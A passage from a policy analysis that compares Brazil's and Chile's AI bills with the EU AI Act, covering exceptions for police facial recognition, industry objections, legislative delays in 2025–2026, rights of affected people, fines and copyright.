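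- To look for victims of crime or missing people, or to respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
- To catch someone in the act of committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge.
- To recapture escaped defendants, and to carry out arrest warrants and restrictive measures that a court has ordered.

In all four cases the use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible official must review the system's result. The ban applies to live identification, so it doesn't stop the police from searching recorded video afterwards. It probably doesn't cover cameras used to admit tenants to a private building either.

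The exception for arrest warrants is the widest. A judge has ordered the arrest of one person, but to find that person the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past. A large city always has outstanding warrants, so the police could claim a reason to run the system every day. Whether they may do so would depend on how narrowly the courts interpret "strictly necessary".

Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and 20 of them have outstanding warrants. If the system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly 85% of the alerts concern the wrong person. An official who checks the images can discard some of these before anyone is stopped. But if the system makes more mistakes with Black people, they will still face more of the wrongful stops.

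The approved text therefore follows the second option in the 2022 submission, because it sets rules for specific uses. But its exceptions are so broad that it could also give police forces a legal basis for cameras they already have, which is what Derechos Digitales had feared a vague law would do.

### The industry's objections

Business groups could make their case at the temporary committee's hearing on self-regulation and good practice on 4 September 2024. The Senado Federal lists five speakers, including a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington, and a lawyer for the CNI, Brazil's national confederation of industry. None of the five represented people affected by public-sector systems.

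The CNI and technology companies accept that some uses of AI need rules. They mainly worry that Brazil would regulate the technology too broadly and too early, before it had much of an AI industry. They think a company shouldn't face heavy duties while it is still developing a model, because the danger depends on how somebody later uses it. A multinational can afford impact assessments and documentation more easily than a start-up with five employees. Developers might then train and launch their products elsewhere, and Brazilian manufacturers would have to import them. Having to pay for copyrighted training material adds another cost that competitors in some countries don't have.

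They also point to overlapping regulators. A hospital's diagnostic software already needs approval from Anvisa, the health regulator, and must comply with data protection law. If a new AI authority interpreted the same risk differently, the manufacturer might have to test the product twice or follow contradictory instructions.

Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that defends digital rights, supported the bill. Its co-founder Bruno Bioni was a member of the Commission of Jurists. In response to the argument about cost, the organisation says that the duties increase with the risk, so the developer of a spelling checker would have almost none. Clear rules can also help innovation, because companies know what they have to prove and customers have more reason to trust the product. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups that includes Data Privacy Brasil, wanted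 the Senate to pass the bill but criticised the exceptions for facial recognition and the removal of social media recommendations from the high-risk list.

The approved text addresses much of the objection about regulators. Anvisa and the other sector authorities keep their powers, while the data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates them and covers areas that have no regulator. Disagreements are still possible, but the hospital's supplier would mainly deal with an agency it already knows. The text also provides for simpler rules for small companies and for trials supervised by a regulator.

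The cost argument is stronger for small companies that make high-risk software, because an impact assessment takes a small firm as much work as a large one. It is much weaker for the systems Venturini studied. Ministries don't relocate abroad to avoid public hearings, and in several of the case studies the supplier had approached the government with a free product. Congress could relax the rules for private developers and still require an assessment whenever a public body uses software to make decisions about people. The approved text instead puts public and private systems largely into the same risk categories.

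### The Chamber of Deputies since 2025

The Chamber set up a special committee on the bill in May 2025. Its chair, Luisa Canziani, had been rapporteur of PL 21/2020, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur of the new bill. In early June 2026, Ribeiro argued in Lisbon for a "living law" on AI, as reported in PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026).

According to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026), the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month. On 9 June, however, Motta ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro's report was unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, and Lins (2026) adds in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate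 first. The Senate's agreement matters because if the deputies amend the bill, it goes back to the senators, who can reject the changes.

By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur during the campaign, as PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) shows.

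Meanwhile, deputies and senators worked on narrower proposals. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) lists human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination among its provisions. These might help a customer rejected by a company's software, but it is less clear that a welfare applicant would count as a consumer. Another bill, PL 846/2026, is closer to Venturini's main concern because it would set rules for governing AI in the public sector. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) mentions this bill and reports that 37 other proposals were by then attached to PL 2338.

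PL 2338 was still in the Chamber in early November, after the elections. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) highlighted its requirement that AI developers pay rights holders. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a priority (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). The same day, the deputies fast-tracked 16 bills, including one that would give police digital platforms' user data without a judge's prior authorisation.

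The Chamber passed a bill that could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special competition rules and sent it to the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). But by 4 December the Chamber had not voted on PL 2338.

The newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate survives the change of legislature, but a special committee does not. If the deputies don't vote before then, the new Chamber will have to decide who takes over the bill, and it could choose a different rapporteur.

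## Chile's AI policy and bill, and the influence of the EU AI Act

Chile adopted a national AI policy before turning to legislation. The government approved the policy by decree in September 2021 and published it in October, with a ten-year term. The policy promoted research, training and infrastructure, and set out principles for ethical use.

MinCiencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the science ministry's account of its work under President Gabriel Boric, says the 2021 policy gave officials no practical way to assess a system's risks or decide what to demand of a supplier. By 2021 the state was already using Alerta Niñez, its risk score for children. In December 2023 the government sent public bodies a circular on the responsible use of AI, with criteria for transparency, explanations, personal data and discrimination.

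The government also updated the policy. The new text, in MinCiencia's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), dates from April 2024 but appeared in the official gazette only in January 2025. The policy applies until 2031. According to CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation published by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce, it has three axes: enabling factors (such as skills and infrastructure), development and adoption, and governance and ethics. Most of the changes were to the governance and ethics axis. The policy's action plan contains 177 initiatives and involves 14 ministries.

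### What a policy can and cannot do

A policy can direct public money and staff. Chile's AI policy helped coordinate ministries that had been running separate AI projects, and the government could revise it in about a year without a majority in Congress. Although a law cannot train officials to recognise a biased dataset, it can require a ministry to have an official who does.

But a policy doesn't bind companies, and it gives the public nothing to enforce. If a family wants to know why Alerta Niñez ranked their child highly, they can point to the principle of transparency, but the ministry can still refuse to answer. A law can give the family a right to an answer and create an authority to punish a refusal. A law also lasts longer, because a new president can replace a policy by decree but needs Congress to repeal a law.

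The update drew on a fairly broad consultation. In 2023, more than 300 people used a UNESCO method to discuss Chile's readiness for AI at six regional meetings and one national meeting held online. Another 640 people answered an online consultation on governance and ethics in early 2024. Venturini had asked Brazil's Senate for a similar mix of meetings and online consultation.

Who took part is less clear. MinCiencia lists civil society among the participants, but according to the summary of the 2024 Rio meeting, Chile's UNESCO process left it out. Both could be true if organisations attended the workshops but had no part in the decisions that followed. The published totals also don't show how many participants had been scored or refused a benefit by a public system.

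### The bill of May 2024

Members of Congress had introduced their own bill on AI and robotics, Boletín 15869-19, in April 2023. It consisted mostly of definitions, principles and prohibitions. MinCiencia thought the bill tried to control harm without encouraging development, and reported warnings that such a detailed scheme would overregulate a young industry. Chile also had no data protection agency to enforce the bill.

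The government presented Boletín 16821-19 on 7 May 2024. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), which contains the bill and the reasons for it, acknowledges the similarity to the EU AI Act. The bill has four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** banned uses, including subliminal manipulation that harms people's health, social scoring that leads to unjustified discrimination, and databases of faces scraped from the internet or security cameras. The list also includes emotion recognition in workplaces, schools, border control and criminal justice.
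- **High:** systems with a significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. These are legal if they meet seven sets of rules.
- **Limited:** systems that could mislead the people who interact with them, such as chatbots. People should know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **No evident risk:** everything else, subject only to the bill's general principles.

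The bill's rules for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, transparency, human supervision, accuracy and security. If a system doesn't meet them, its operator has to switch it off, recall it or take it off the market. Operators include both the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The bill expressly includes state bodies in both groups, so the ministry that ran Alerta Niñez would have had to follow the same rules as a bank.

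It would have had no additional duties, however. The rules for high-risk systems don't require a public body to consult the people affected or study the effects on their rights before it starts using a system. It is also uncertain whether a score for children would count as high-risk, because the bill gives only general criteria and leaves the list to a later regulation by the science ministry. One part of the government would therefore decide how strictly to regulate the others.

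An advisory council would propose the list and update it at least every two years. The science minister, or an official the minister chose, would chair the council. It would have 15 other members: eight from state bodies, three academics, two from the technology industry and two from civil society. The minister would also appoint the seven academic, industry and civil society members. Affected groups would have no seats of their own, so a tenants' association or an Indigenous community would have to compete for one of the two civil society seats.

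The bill doesn't apply to AI for national defence, and the defence ministry would keep the list of exempt systems confidential. It also exempts research before a product's release, as long as the researchers respect fundamental rights and don't test the system in real conditions.

The new data protection agency would supervise the law, handle complaints and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (a Chilean tax unit), or roughly 1.5 million US dollars. A fine may do little to deter a ministry, since it only moves public money from one account to another. An order to stop using a system would be a stronger deterrent. Anyone "may" tell the agency about a serious incident, such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights, but reporting is voluntary.

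People who suffer damage could sue, but only if they could prove fault. A family would have to show that the ministry or its supplier was negligent, usually without access to the code or test results. The Brazilian text at least lets judges shift the burden of proof to the company.

### From the Chamber to the Senate

Congress merged the two bills and used the government's text as the basis. The deputies' science committee counted 41 public hearings, 24 on the earlier bill and 17 on the government's. Before that, a Senate working group had brought in more than 120 professionals, among them philosophers, journalists and engineers.

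The only cost the government had declared was the salary of one department head in the science ministry, and some deputies in the Chamber's finance committee doubted that this was enough. The committee recommended rejecting the article on spending. The government then deleted the article, which removed both the objection and the post. The agency will need funding for specialists if it is to examine high-risk systems throughout the economy.

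The Chamber approved the bill in general in 2025 by 63 votes to 47, with six abstentions. The science committee worked through more than 100 amendments and finished on 6 October 2025. Deputies had asked for separate votes on some provisions, and according to MinCiencia the bill did not reach the Senate complete, although CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* presents it as a comprehensive framework. The outgoing government based its recommendations on the committee's version rather than the text the Senate received.

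T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in late August that President José Antonio Kast's government, in office since March 2026, would replace the bill's whole text within days. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the existing bill "incongruent" and objected to its European focus on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. In the new version, the government would look to the United States and Singapore and try to attract investment.

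In October the minister, Lincolao, was still preparing it. According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), Lincolao wanted a more flexible law without risk categories and called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. The experts Corvalán (2026) interviewed for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* thought the challenge would be to reduce bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

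A law could drop the risk categories and still let a family demand an explanation and a human review. Data protection laws give people rights over their data without sorting databases into tiers, and Venturini's demand for an assessment of every public system doesn't depend on tiers either. But if the government removes the duties attached to the high-risk tier and puts no rights in their place, the family will be in the same position as under the 2021 policy.

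Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the draft. One dispute concerned a tax break that would let technology companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately instead of over several years.

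The Senate's science committee waited for the new text, which didn't arrive. In November it unanimously approved the idea of legislating on the existing bill and sent it to the floor, as CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* reports. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments and expected the ministry's proposal by then. This vote only means that the senators want some law on AI, and they can still rewrite every article.

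The proposed regulator may also start late. Chile's new data protection law was due to take effect in December 2026, but in October a Senate committee backed the idea of postponing it for a year to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The law gives people a right to an explanation and human intervention when a decision about them is automated. A delay would postpone these protections, which the AI bill lacks, as well as the agency meant to enforce the bill.

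### What Chile and Brazil took from Europe

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for some others and imposes few requirements on the rest. The Chilean bill's seven sets of rules for high-risk systems cover the same subjects as Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, in the same order. The bill also defines "profiling", a European legal term, although none of its rules for high-risk systems use it.

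| | EU AI Act | Brazil, approved text of December 2024 | Chile, bill of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | In an annex to the law | In the bill; the regulator can add to it | In a later regulation by the science ministry |
| Assessment before use | Effects on fundamental rights, mainly for public bodies and providers of public services | Algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems | Continuous risk management, with no separate study of rights |
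| Rights of affected people | Explanation of some high-risk decisions; complaint to an authority | Explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems | Complaint to the data protection agency |
| Predicting individual crime | Banned if based only on profiling or personality | Banned if based on personality or past behaviour | Not on the list of banned uses |
| Civil liability | Left to other laws | Consumer and civil codes, with help on the burden of proof | Fault |

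Brazil changed the European model most in its chapter on rights. In the EU, the right to human intervention in automated decisions comes mainly from data protection law. Brazil's Commission of Jurists put such rights in the AI bill itself, alongside the duties of developers and users. It also added a strict liability rule, which the Senate later removed. Chile adopted the EU's requirements for products but left out much of what the EU requires of the public bodies that use them.

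A few changes to a ban can also greatly alter its effect. In 2022, when Derechos Digitales asked Brazil's Senate for limits on facial recognition, European legislators were still debating their own. The final EU AI Act bans the police from using live remote facial recognition in public places except to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve the use first.

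Chile's 2024 bill bans everyone except the police and prosecutors from using live biometric identification in public places. They could use it to prevent, investigate, detect or punish anything above a petty offence, and to protect public security. The exemption's wording closely follows the EU Act's definition of law enforcement. The Chilean ban would therefore stop a shopping centre from scanning its visitors, but it wouldn't stop the police, who are the target of the European ban. The police and prosecutors would have to comply with other laws, but the AI bill itself doesn't require them to get a judge's permission.

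This is probably because Chile's drafters worked partly from an earlier European text. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban all live identification in public places, and to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. Chile kept the Parliament's longer list for emotion recognition, but for facial recognition it added an exception wide enough to cover almost all police work.

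Brazil's approved text is closer to the final Act on this point. But its exception for arrest warrants is broader, because the European exception for finding suspects applies only to serious crimes listed in the Act.

The fines differ too. For a banned practice, a company in the EU can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a group with a turnover of 10 billion euros is 700 million euros. In Chile, the same group would face a fine of about 1.5 million dollars per infringement, which it could treat as a cost of doing business.

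Copyright is one area where Chile's government took its own approach. The 2024 bill allows statistical analysis of large quantities of protected works, as long as this doesn't disguise ordinary exploitation of them. Developers in Chile could train models under this exception without buying licences, whereas Brazil's bill requires developers to pay rights holders.

### The dispute over an imported model

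The practical case for following Europe is that EU officials have already done much of the drafting and that similar rules make trade easier. MinCiencia argues that systems developed in Chile would meet the requirements of other markets. For example, a Chilean company that sells recruitment software in Spain has to comply with the EU AI Act anyway. If Chile requires the same documentation, the company can use it in both countries.

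This benefit is small for the systems Venturini studied, such as Alerta Niñez, which nobody planned to export. A data quality rule copied from Europe might help with the bias in Alerta Niñez's records, but only if an official knows how Chilean welfare records were created, and the drafters would still have to work that out themselves.

Critics also point out that the Act depends on institutions that Europe already has. It requires working data protection authorities, bodies that can test products, and technical standards that define what a vague word like "accuracy" means for a particular system. Chile plans to give the job to an agency that is still being set up. It might end up with a law that looks as strict as the European one but without the staff to read the documents companies submit.

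Dependence on foreign technology makes enforcement harder. MinCiencia, citing the OECD, says the United States, China and Europe develop more than 90% of advanced AI models. If a Chilean hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on an American model, the hospital and the local importer may not have the information the regulator asks for.

This is partly an argument for shared rules. A large developer that has prepared technical documents for EU regulators can send them to Chilean regulators with little extra work, but it might ignore a requirement unique to Chile or stop selling there. Latin American governments could strengthen their bargaining position by making the same demands together.

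Industry critics object that Europe's caution would stop Chilean companies before they had grown. The 2024 bill already tries to reduce the burden, with lighter standards for small companies and "sandboxes", in which a developer tests a product under a public body's supervision. A developer that follows the agreed plan would be exempt from fines but would still have to pay for any harm. Since most software falls outside the high-risk tier, the bill would probably burden a typical start-up less than critics suggest, though one that scores job applicants or patients would have more reason to worry.

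Following the United States or Singapore would also mean importing a model. Chile could adopt their more permissive approach to AI, but not their courts, consumer laws and civil services. Replacing a European text with an American or Asian one also doesn't answer Venturini's complaint about the lack of Latin American participation unless the government consults the people affected.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for most uses until December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay weakens the claim that Latin America would be adopting a tested model, because Europe has little experience with the part of the Act that Chile copied most closely. It also supports critics who doubt that Chile's institutions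 could cope.

The delay is a weaker argument against the protections themselves. Chile can require a ministry to publish how a benefits score works, or to give applicants a human review, without waiting for a European technical standard. It could introduce those rules for the public sector now and phase in the product requirements once there are standards and inspectors.

Peru's Congress instead passed a short law in July 2023, Law 31814, which promotes AI and lists principles but leaves the detail to the executive. The government issued the regulation in September 2025, with banned and high-risk uses much like those in the EU AI Act. This gave Peru binding rules while Brazil and Chile were still debating their bills, but a future government could loosen the regulation without Congress's approval.
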